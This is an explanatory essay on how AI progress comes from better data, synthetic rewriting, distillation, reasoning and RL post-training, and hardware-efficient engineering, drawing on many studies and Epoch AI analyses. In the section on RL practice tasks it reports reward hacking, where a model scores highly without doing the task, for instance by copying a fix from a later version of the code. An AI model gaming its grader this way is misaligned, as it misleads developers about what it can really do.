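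At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× (1.51× a year), while better recipes gave 3.7× (1.24× a year). Byrnes had guessed that better data cut the cost of matching GPT-2 by a factor of 8. His guess and the experiment cover similar changes, because nanochat, the cheap model he looked at, was trained on carefully selected educational pages.

The experimenters also reported that the gains from better recipes and better data are mostly independent, so a better recipe doesn't need particular data. When they gave each recipe and each data collection a fixed effect on the benchmark score, the sum of the two effects accounted for 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

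If the gains were fully independent in terms of compute, they would multiply to about 44×. But when the experimenters changed the recipe and the data together, they measured a joint gain of 1.57× a year, which compounds to only about 15× over six years. Even the top of their error range, 1.65× a year, compounds to about 20×. Assuming that the separate gains both start from the 2019 recipe and data, the compute-equivalent gains are:

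| | 2019 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 1× | 12.0× |
| 2025 recipe | 3.7× | about 15× |

The new recipe gives a factor of 3.7 with the old data but only about 1.25 with the new data. A fit can account for most of the variation across 49 combinations and still be far off for the most important one, which has the newest recipe and the newest data. The 88% also describes benchmark scores, and effects that simply add together in scores don't necessarily multiply together in compute.

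Scale could explain part of the shortfall. With 2025 data, the old recipe reaches the target score with about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so that comparison between recipes involves much smaller training runs, where newer recipes may have less of an advantage. The old recipe and the old data may also have shared some weaknesses, so that improving either one left less to gain from improving the other.

Data still accounts for most of the joint gain, about 72% on a logarithmic scale, when averaged over the two orders in which the improvements can be made, as in a Shapley calculation. The experiment doesn't support multiplying 12.0 by 3.7.

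The experimenters tuned little besides the learning rate, and they caution that different recipes or collections could change the figures considerably. All the models used the same tokeniser and handled at most 2,048 tokens at once, so the experiment leaves out improvements in tokenisers and in handling long texts. It also leaves out post-training, and it omits most new sources of data, such as expert answers, because most of the collections are selections from the same web archive.

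How good a dataset looks depends partly on the benchmarks. Models trained on The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, legal opinions and medical papers, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The experimenters weren't surprised, since such documents may do little to prepare a model for multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A test of legal or medical knowledge might have reversed the order.

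Their largest budget is also about ten million times smaller than the 10²⁶ FLOP of a recent large training run. They think better recipes helped mainly by making larger runs possible, because they prevented instability and memory shortages, and that small models barely benefit from this. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good.

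### When unfiltered text is better

Mohri and colleagues tested this suspicion by giving models a fixed supply of text and increasing the compute. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, for up to 100 billion tokens in total, repeating the text many times. They scored each model by its average loss on three other collections of text, two of which consist of educational or synthetic documents.

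With little compute, the unfiltered sample was the worst choice. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually beat all five filtered versions. The 15-million-parameter model did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained.

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which may be too little for any model, so Mohri and colleagues also tested 100 million tokens from that filter, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

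They also deliberately added two kinds of junk to the sample, random strings of letters and other web pages with their words in random order. Both kinds harmed small models but harmed larger ones less. After about 11 billion tokens of training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with most of the scrambled mixtures than with the clean sample alone. Scrambled text still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris", and a large enough model can apparently learn from this without scrambling its own sentences.

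False statements would be more harmful than noise. A model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will probably learn it. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to several subjects in the MMLU exam and found at least ten times as many that supported the right answer as contradicted it. The check was brief, and they caution that models trained on everything may learn some rare errors.

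The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform the RefinedWeb version rises quickly with the amount of text. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text became better after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues extend these trends to a Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens and predict that unfiltered text will outperform RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOP.

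Extrapolating with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters gives about the same answer as extrapolating with four passes through the data. But both extrapolations extend the trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any in the experiments, and they cover only the comparison with RefinedWeb. The study also didn't include mixture-of-experts models or post-training.

These results are compatible with the 12-fold gain from better data because compute was scarce in one experiment and text was scarce in the other. With 10¹⁹ FLOP and the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a developer would train on about 6 billion tokens, which is less than even OpenWebText contains. Each token from a bad page would therefore take the place of one from a good page. In the other experiment, there was enough compute to train on all the text repeatedly, so discarding a page meant losing whatever the models could learn from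 it, and developers could replace it only by repeating other pages.

The gain from filtering a fixed pool of data therefore shrinks as compute grows and eventually becomes a loss, whereas the Transformer's gain over the LSTM increases with compute.

Current frontier models fall somewhere between these cases. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest pre-training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 1/2,000 of their predicted crossover. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run would need about 40 trillion tokens. The strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline dataset has 3.8 trillion, and the RefinedWeb rules would leave about 31 trillion of the 240-trillion-token pool. So filtering probably still helps at the frontier, but the strictest filters leave too little text.

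### The supply of human text

Developers can loosen their filters to get more data only until they have used all the available text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public, human-written text good enough for training, after allowing for repeated use. Epoch AI, which published the study, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If 2024 trends continued, developers would use all of this text between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of it.

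Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite growth of about 3% a year in the supply of web text, compared with 4× a year for pre-training compute. Under Chinchilla scaling, four times the compute calls for about twice the text, so demand for text doubles about every year. The shortage arises because compute is growing. If compute stopped growing, demand for text would level off, and better filtering would keep more of its value.

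Developers can stretch a limited supply of data by repeating it, but only up to a point. *Pre-training under infinite compute* tests models trained on just 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With standard methods, too many passes over the text made the models overfit, meaning they learned its peculiarities and got worse at predicting new text. Adding parameters also stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

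Two old techniques, weight decay and ensembling, improved results. Weight decay discourages a model from relying on very large parameter values. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times stronger than usual, and with it, bigger models kept getting better. Ensembling combines separately trained models by averaging their predictions. An ensemble of just three models with 300 million parameters each beat the best result the researchers predicted for a single model of any size.

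Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two combined. This figure is the predicted limit as the number of models and their size both go to infinity, so no training run reached it. But in a more practical test, an ensemble further trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text beat standard training on the full 73 billion.

These methods need less data but more compute, because they go through the text 8 or 16 times and train several oversized models instead of one. Measured by compute-equivalent gain, they might look like a step backwards for a developer who still has plenty of fresh text. They become valuable when compute grows faster than the supply of text, so this kind of software progress depends directly on hardware.

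### Training on rewritten text

Synthetic data is another way to turn compute into training text. In a follow-up, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again started with 200 million tokens and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each web page up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia. They then trained models with 300 million parameters on a mix of the rewrites and the original pages.

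The models became better at predicting ordinary web text, even though the rewrites were in a different style. With 32 rewrites per page, they did as well as the standard method would with 1.48 times as much real text, and more rewrites seemed unlikely to help much. Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long document raised the multiple to 1.64. Splitting each page into parts and inserting explanations of how one part led to the next raised it to 1.80.

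The rewriting model had about 27 times as many parameters as the students and was trained on text beyond those 200 million tokens, so some of the gain could come from knowledge it passed to them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, particularly for the inserted explanations. They argue from further tests and earlier studies that it doesn't explain the whole gain, and that a model trained only on the same limited text could produce similar gains if it were large enough to follow instructions.

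Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues tested that more directly in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026). They started with 5 billion tokens of educational web text. For each student model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on those same tokens, using less compute than they gave the student. The rewriter turned pages into tutorials, tables, question-and-answer lists or mathematical explanations. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, students trained on a mix of original and rewritten pages beat the best student trained on original pages alone.

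Such a rewriter could not add outside knowledge, at least not from its training data. The gain must come from making better use of the same text, perhaps because a second version of a page gives the student different words to predict from the same facts. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) makes a stronger claim for a method that adapts its synthetic text to the model being trained. Models with 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters did better on synthetic text based on a limited collection than on the same amount of entirely original text. If that holds for much larger models, a shortage of human text would limit growth less than the estimates of the supply suggest.

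### The compute behind the teacher

Roberts and colleagues also studied the more common case, in which a developer has plenty of web text and borrows somebody else's model to rewrite it. They count the compute as

C = 6ND + 4N_r RD

where N is the number of parameters in the student, D the number of training tokens, N_r the number of parameters in the rewriter, and R the share of the tokens that are rewrites. The first term is the student's training. The second is the compute for the rewriter to read each page and write the new version, at about 2N_r FLOP per token for each.

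The rewriter in this experiment was SmolLM2, a public model with 1.7 billion parameters. For a student with 22 billion parameters and rewrites making up 32% of its data, rewriting uses less than 2% of the total compute. Rewriting uses a larger share when the student is small, which helps explain why the best proportion of rewrites rose with total compute, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP.

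The student trained with 10²² FLOP predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 collections but was slightly worse on average. SmolLM2's own training took about 11 times as much compute, so a student can apparently surpass its teacher on many kinds of text with much less. However, another student trained with 10²² FLOP and no rewrites also beat SmolLM2 on 6 of the 16. The rewrites helped most on computer code, which SmolLM2 had been trained on and which was scarce in the student's web pages. The student was still far behind its teacher on code, where the rewrites seem to have worked mainly by passing on what SmolLM2 had learned.

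The formula leaves out the 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP used to train the rewriter. Including that compute would make the student's total about 12 times larger. A developer who can download SmolLM2 for free can reasonably leave it out, but doing so would be misleading in a calculation of how much compute a society needs to produce such a student from scratch.

Distillation raises the same problem more sharply. In its classic form, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next word, instead of only from the word that follows in the text. These probabilities contain much more information. After "The cat sat on the", the text shows only "mat", while the teacher's probabilities can also show that "sofa" was likely and "theorem" was not.

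DistilBERT, an early example, was a smaller copy of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took only 3% as much compute, according to Epoch AI's Ho. Studies that count only DistilBERT's compute would show an efficiency gain of about 30-fold. But a developer who had neither model would have to train BERT first, so producing DistilBERT would take 103% of BERT's compute.

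The teacher's compute can be spread across many students. Ten such students would take 130 units including the teacher, or 13 each. Learning from a teacher therefore saves compute once the teacher exists and many people can use it, but it doesn't make reaching that capability for the first time 30 times more efficient. The most capable models usually have no better model to learn from, but Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

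Distillation can help even when no individual teacher is larger than the student. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight small models into one model of the same size as each member, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. A student distilled from a single teacher of its own size also reached a lower loss than that teacher. These methods still need extra compute to train the teachers.

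### Why prices fall

Distillation complicates estimates based on prices even more, because a small student is cheaper to run as well as to train. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices companies charged for using language models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark, to account for reasoning models, which often cost less per token but write many more.

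One study estimated how fast the cost of a given benchmark score fell, using only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The study had only 13 data points for a benchmark of real programming tasks, and could not establish that prices had fallen at all on that benchmark.

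The prices of models that anyone can download help separate technical progress from competition, because many companies can offer the same model and none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. The cost of reaching a given score with these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both tests. Allowing for chips that become about 30% cheaper every year leaves a fall of a little over 3-fold a year.

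*The Price of Progress* calls this remainder algorithmic progress but defines the term broadly enough to include better data and distillation. The estimate is also uncertain. Its 90% interval for science questions runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold, and it drops to 0.85-fold, meaning no progress, when all downloadable models are included instead of only the best value ones. Prices fell much faster for high scores than for low ones, by 31-fold a year in the top group of models on the science test and 1.7-fold in the bottom group. Distillation is one possible reason, since developers of a cheap model can learn from an expensive one that has just reached a high score.

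Making a model's answers cheaper can require more training compute. Developers often train a small model on far more text than Chinchilla scaling recommends, because the extra training cost is worthwhile if millions of people will use the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting the compute per answer tenfold through methods like this takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. It gives this as one reason the raw price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

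The same paper describes it as somewhat reassuring that the adjusted fall in price, about 3-fold a year, is close to estimates of progress in training efficiency. Byrnes thinks the match is a coincidence. In his view, estimates of training efficiency mostly reflect the growing advantage of Transformers at larger scales, while prices fall mainly because developers distil better and better frontier models into small ones.

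Distillation can lower the price of a fixed score more than once, because that price depends on how good the student model is. If a 50-billion-parameter model learns from this year's best model instead of last year's, it will probably score higher at the same running cost. Small models can then reach scores that used to require a large model, and the price of those scores falls again. The objection that distillation can lower prices only once is right about the gap between student and teacher, which narrows suddenly when developers first use distillation. After that, small and large models should improve at the same pace.

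Byrnes does not measure how much of the fall in price comes from distillation, and better architectures and data surely contribute too. If he is right, the 3-fold annual fall depends on a steady supply of better teacher models. Developers have so far produced these partly by training larger models, so if training compute stopped growing, prices would eventually fall more slowly, unless better data or methods could improve the teacher models instead.

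## Post-training, reasoning and computing at the time of use

Developers can also improve a model after pre-training, and much of the progress at the frontier since 2024 seems to have come from this stage. A pre-trained model only continues text. Given a question, it might answer, or it might write five more questions, because web pages contain both. Developers usually begin by training it on examples of good answers written by people or other models, using the same procedure as in pre-training but far less text.

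In the second stage, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of copying examples. InstructGPT went through both stages, which Davidson and colleagues estimate took about 0.3% as much compute as GPT-3's original training.

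Since OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, developers have done much more RL on problems whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, a common method, the model might write 16 solutions to the same mathematics problem. A program gives each correct solution 1 point and each wrong one 0, then subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct solution counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. Training then makes correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. Nobody shows the model how to reason, but if solutions that try a step, check it and start again are correct more often, they become more common, and the model's solutions get longer.

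Developers can also give a model tools, which are programs it can call, such as a calculator or web browser. Scaffolding is ordinary software around the model that splits a task into steps, stores notes and passes work between copies of the model.

### Converting improvements into training compute

Davidson and colleagues surveyed 14 improvements of this kind in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They searched published results for cases where a small model with the improvement beat a larger model without it, rather than running their own experiments.

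Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, and learning to use the tools added only about 0.1%. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The ratio of these training figures gives a compute-equivalent gain of more than 20. This is a lower bound because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, but it assumes that the two models' underlying recipes were equally efficient. On general question answering, a comparison with another large model gave a gain of more than 7. Translation did not improve significantly, even though one of the tools was a translator.

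The gain from prompting a model to reason step by step is easier to express in terms of training compute, because Google trained PaLM models of several sizes on the same amount of text, which makes their training compute proportional to their number of parameters. On two sets of mathematics problems, step-by-step prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than moving to 540 billion parameters did. The gain was therefore equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training compute (540/62).

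Some of the other results were:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser (WebGPT) | about 13× on long answers | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | about 2× to more than 26× | none | 5× to 50× |
| Reasoning step by step | about 9× on several tests | none | up to 10× |
| Scaffold that searches through possible solutions (LATS) | more than 10× on programming | none | about 80× |
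| Training on cleaned scientific text, then taking a majority vote among answers | more than 2,000× on mathematics, more than 6× on science | 10% | more than 16× to 64× |

Ho of Epoch AI says that each improvement in the survey usually gave a gain of 5× to 30×. These gains can't simply be multiplied together, because they come from different tests, and Davidson and colleagues didn't know how large the combined gain would be. They also measured each gain only at the scale used in the original paper. Several of these methods work much better in large models, so post-training improvements can also depend on scale. For instance, solved examples did little for the smaller versions of GPT-3, and step-by-step prompting usually helps more as models grow.

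### What reasoning was worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, applies the same idea to o1 and its early successors. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their training compute. They used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute used for the reasoning model's likely starting point.

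On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, this gave o1 a gain of about 9× over GPT-4o. The estimate was roughly 10× after adding two sets of competition mathematics problems and several other pairs of models. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from.

The estimate is rough. Ho and Berg had to guess which model each reasoning model started from, and o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. For Anthropic's Claude models, individual gains ranged from 1× to 100×. The curve also includes the effects of other improvements that successive GPT models shared, which makes extra compute look more valuable than it is and probably makes the estimated gain from reasoning too low.

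Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning was plausibly a larger improvement than the Transformer, at least on these tests. The comparison depends on scale, since Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers gave a notable model in 2023 a 352-fold gain.

About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models did little better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction, and OpenAI reportedly found almost no gain from an early version of o1 in personal writing and editing. One explanation is that a program can check a mathematical answer but can't easily judge a story. But that doesn't explain why reasoning models beat the much larger GPT-4.5 on a test of creative, open-ended answers. Most benchmarks use closed questions with checkable answers, so the 10× figure may not apply to work that is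 harder to grade.

### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

Earlier generations of GPT each used about 100 times more compute than the one before. At that rate, GPT-5's pre-training would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 while beating it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

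In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tested whether larger pre-training runs had stopped working by extrapolating from Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other. Based on this extrapolation, GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected for a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute.

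That also casts doubt on Mertens and colleagues' finding that GPT-4.5 was inefficient. They assumed it used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Transformer's figures imply about 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and therefore about 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI turned to post-training because it was cheaper. Most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute and cost far less. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would give similar performance for about one-ninth of the total cost.

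OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the experiment compute and the post-training data. Larger models cost more to run through practice problems, and each change to the method needs testing. OpenAI also faced pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding.

GPT-5's smaller final training run is therefore good evidence that a better model doesn't always need a larger run. It isn't evidence of progress without more hardware, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was growing. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that this spending, which covers both experiments and final training runs, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's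 compute in 2024 went to experiments.

The saving may also have been temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it in eight months, and further growth would then require a much larger total budget. Epoch AI did not expect this pace to last much more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, leads Epoch AI's capabilities index, but one cannot tell from its score whether the prediction about compute was right.

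### Moving compute from training to use

A reasoning model writes many more tokens for each answer. Ho and Berg found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without its extended thinking mode, and that turning the mode on multiplied this by another 10 to 20. With the mode on, it therefore wrote 20 to 60 times as many tokens as the older model.

They estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. If the total is 10×, each contributed a little over 3×. But the part they attribute to training already includes the twofold to threefold increase in tokens, so training's gain at constant inference compute is probably smaller than 3×.

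Whether this saves compute overall depends on how much people use the model. Suppose an ordinary model has N parameters and trains on D tokens, which takes about 6ND FLOP. Writing a token takes about 2N FLOP, so if users want Q tokens of answers over the model's lifetime, the total is

6ND + 2NQ

A reasoning model with the same ability might need only a tenth of the training compute. Under Chinchilla scaling, it would have about 3.2 times fewer parameters and train on 3.2 times less text. If it writes 30 times as many tokens to answer the same questions, its total is about

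0.6ND + 19NQ

The two totals are equal when Q is about 0.32D. If the ordinary model would have trained on 10 trillion tokens, the reasoning model uses less compute in total until it has answered questions that would have taken the ordinary model about 3.2 trillion tokens, and more after that. The break-even point is about 50% of D with 20 times as many tokens per answer, and about 15% with 60 times as many. This simplified calculation ignores the compute used for RL and assumes that every question needs long reasoning.

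Letting a model think longer is therefore a good substitute for a larger training run for a few hard problems. It works poorly for a service with hundreds of millions of users, unless the model can answer most questions briefly. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would have to choose between serving more people and letting the model think longer.

Better software can reduce the extra compute that reasoning uses. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers but penalizes thinking time. On some tests, including competition mathematics, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its solutions again. Muse Spark can also run several agents in parallel on one problem, which limits the user's wait, but each agent still uses compute.

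### How reinforcement learning scales

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured what additional RL compute buys. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. The share of correct answers, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

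C is the RL compute, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. For their best recipe, B was about 2, so a run makes 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, after which more compute adds almost nothing.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one test, doing the calculations in the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The less precise version would never reach 55% with any amount of compute, so the compute-equivalent gain at that score is undefined. But as with the changes to Transformers, the value of one improvement depends on the others. When Khatri and colleagues removed the extra precision from their full recipe, it made little difference to the same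 model, presumably because other parts of the recipe prevented the same errors.

Some changes to training improve results only in long runs. Training on more problems at a time, or letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling. A laboratory with only enough computing for short runs might reject both changes. To avoid this, Khatri and colleagues fit a curve to the early part of a run and extrapolate. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) closely predicted the result at 100,000.

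This method reduces the compute needed for research, but the study behind it still took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues write that without such predictions, progress had depended on large experiments, which shut out most academic researchers. Their recipe combined existing methods rather than new ones, so most of that compute went into finding out which ideas work at scale.

More recent evidence on how long the gains continue is mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps, fitted two formulas to the results, and then continued to step 350, almost doubling the compute. One was Khatri and colleagues' curve, which has a ceiling. The other was a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which adds the same number of points with every doubling of compute and has no ceiling. The straight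 line predicted the later results better when the model trained only on mathematics, but when training included coding problems, gains levelled off and the curve did better. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and much less so for coding and planning.

Meta reports straight-line gains of this kind on Muse Spark's training problems, and steady improvement on tasks outside its training. Meta is describing its own product, however, and it measures RL in training steps instead of FLOP. The results also don't rule out a ceiling, because Cheng and colleagues found that the two formulas are often almost indistinguishable over the range used to fit them and diverge only beyond it.

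Gains on one kind of problem don't reliably carry over to others. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

### What the base model has to supply

RL can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. If a model solves a problem 3% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 39% chance of including at least one success. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is under 2%, and almost all of the compute goes to groups in which every attempt fails. In those groups, every score equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing. This is one reason to think, as Epoch AI's Ho does, that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2.

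Larger models also make better use of RL. When Khatri and colleagues applied their recipe to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. Saving GPU-hours in RL can therefore depend on using more compute in pre-training.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the connection between pre-training and RL using chess, where all the training data could be controlled. The loss after pre-training predicted performance well after a given amount of RL, and the rate of improvement during RL rose roughly in proportion to the amount of pre-training text. If language models behave the same way, pre-training and RL multiply each other's value, and RL would give steadily smaller returns on a base model that never improved.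 But chess has simple rules and a clear winner, so the exact relationship may not carry over to language models.

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches models new abilities. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that RL mostly makes rare successes reliable. RL-trained models do better than base models when each gets one or a few attempts, but base models often catch up when both get many. On this view, RL resembles a way of saving inference compute, since a model can solve in one attempt what would otherwise take hundreds.

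Cheng and colleagues found evidence for this view and some against it. In mathematics, RL usually raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised both rates, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024.

They also compared the strategies in 16 solutions to each of 240 questions. After RL, the model used fewer different strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 solutions. That doesn't prove the strategy was new, because the base model might have used it in a 17th attempt. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model chooses strategies it already has can explain both the gains and the losses.

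The dispute bears on how much post-training could achieve without better base models. If RL mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, it should stop producing gains once a model consistently succeeds at every task it could already do occasionally. Those gains could still be very useful, since a model that completes a task once in a hundred attempts has little practical value if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded.

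### The cost and supply of practice tasks

RL also needs tasks for the model to practise on. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader, and takes place in an environment, which determines the actions the model can take and their effects. An environment might be a copy of a company's code that contains a bug, where the grader runs tests to check whether the model has fixed it. Other environments might imitate a spreadsheet program or a shopping website.

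For *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026), Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build environments. Most said a task costs $200 to $2,000, or in rare cases $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

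Compute still costs more than environments. Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task they train on. If Anthropic spent $1 billion on tasks at $2,000 each, it would get 500,000 tasks and need another $1.2 billion of compute to train on them. At $200 each, it would get 5 million tasks but need $12 billion of compute. OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, so even a $1 billion budget for environments would be small by comparison.

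Cheap tasks can also waste the compute. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might find the corrected code in a later version of the project. Preventing this takes many rounds of testing. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one suggested discarding a task when the success rate reaches about 70%. Developers therefore keep needing harder tasks as their models improve.

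Finding experts to write tasks is apparently easier than managing them and checking their work. That difficulty limits progress but has little to do with chips. Khatri and colleagues' ceilings apply to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so better tasks might raise them even if pre-training runs stopped growing. Developers would still need compute to train on the new tasks.

### Overall pace

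The pace of frontier progress nearly doubled around the time that reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on Epoch's index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The acceleration began about five months before o1 was released, so other improvements may have started it. The index also can't separate the effect of RL from that of more compute or better pre-training. Meta, for instance, says that it rebuilt its pre-training methods for Muse Spark and can now match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute.

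Results in September 2026 were still uneven between subjects. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 points on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Programs can check much of the work in both subjects, so ease of checking alone doesn't determine which abilities improve most.

Nobody outside the laboratories can turn these gains into a yearly rate for post-training because, as Epoch AI's Ho points out, developers publish too little about the compute it takes. The 10× gain for early reasoning models measures one large step, not how often such steps occur. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, once gave a rate of 3× a year for post-training, but Anthropic called this an informal estimate and didn't explain how it reached the number.

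## Engineering that fits software to hardware

Chips rarely work at their rated speed. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can in theory do 312 trillion FLOP a second when multiplying tables of numbers, but it often waits for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that a program uses. Engineers who raise it can finish a training run sooner and for less money, but the run still needs about as many FLOP, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 1.

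### Moving less data

FlashAttention, the best-known work of this kind, relies on the difference in size and speed between a chip's two main kinds of memory. An A100's large memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and supplies data at up to 2 terabytes a second. Its small memory is about ten times faster but holds only about 20 megabytes.

A standard program calculates attention for a passage of N tokens by writing an N × N table of scores to the large memory. It then reads the table back, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, writes the weights out and reads them again. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids these transfers by splitting the calculation into blocks that fit in the small memory. Softmax needs a total over a whole row of scores, which no single block contains, so the program gets the exact answer by keeping a running total and rescaling its earlier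 results as each block arrives. When training needs the scores again, the program recalculates them instead of storing them.

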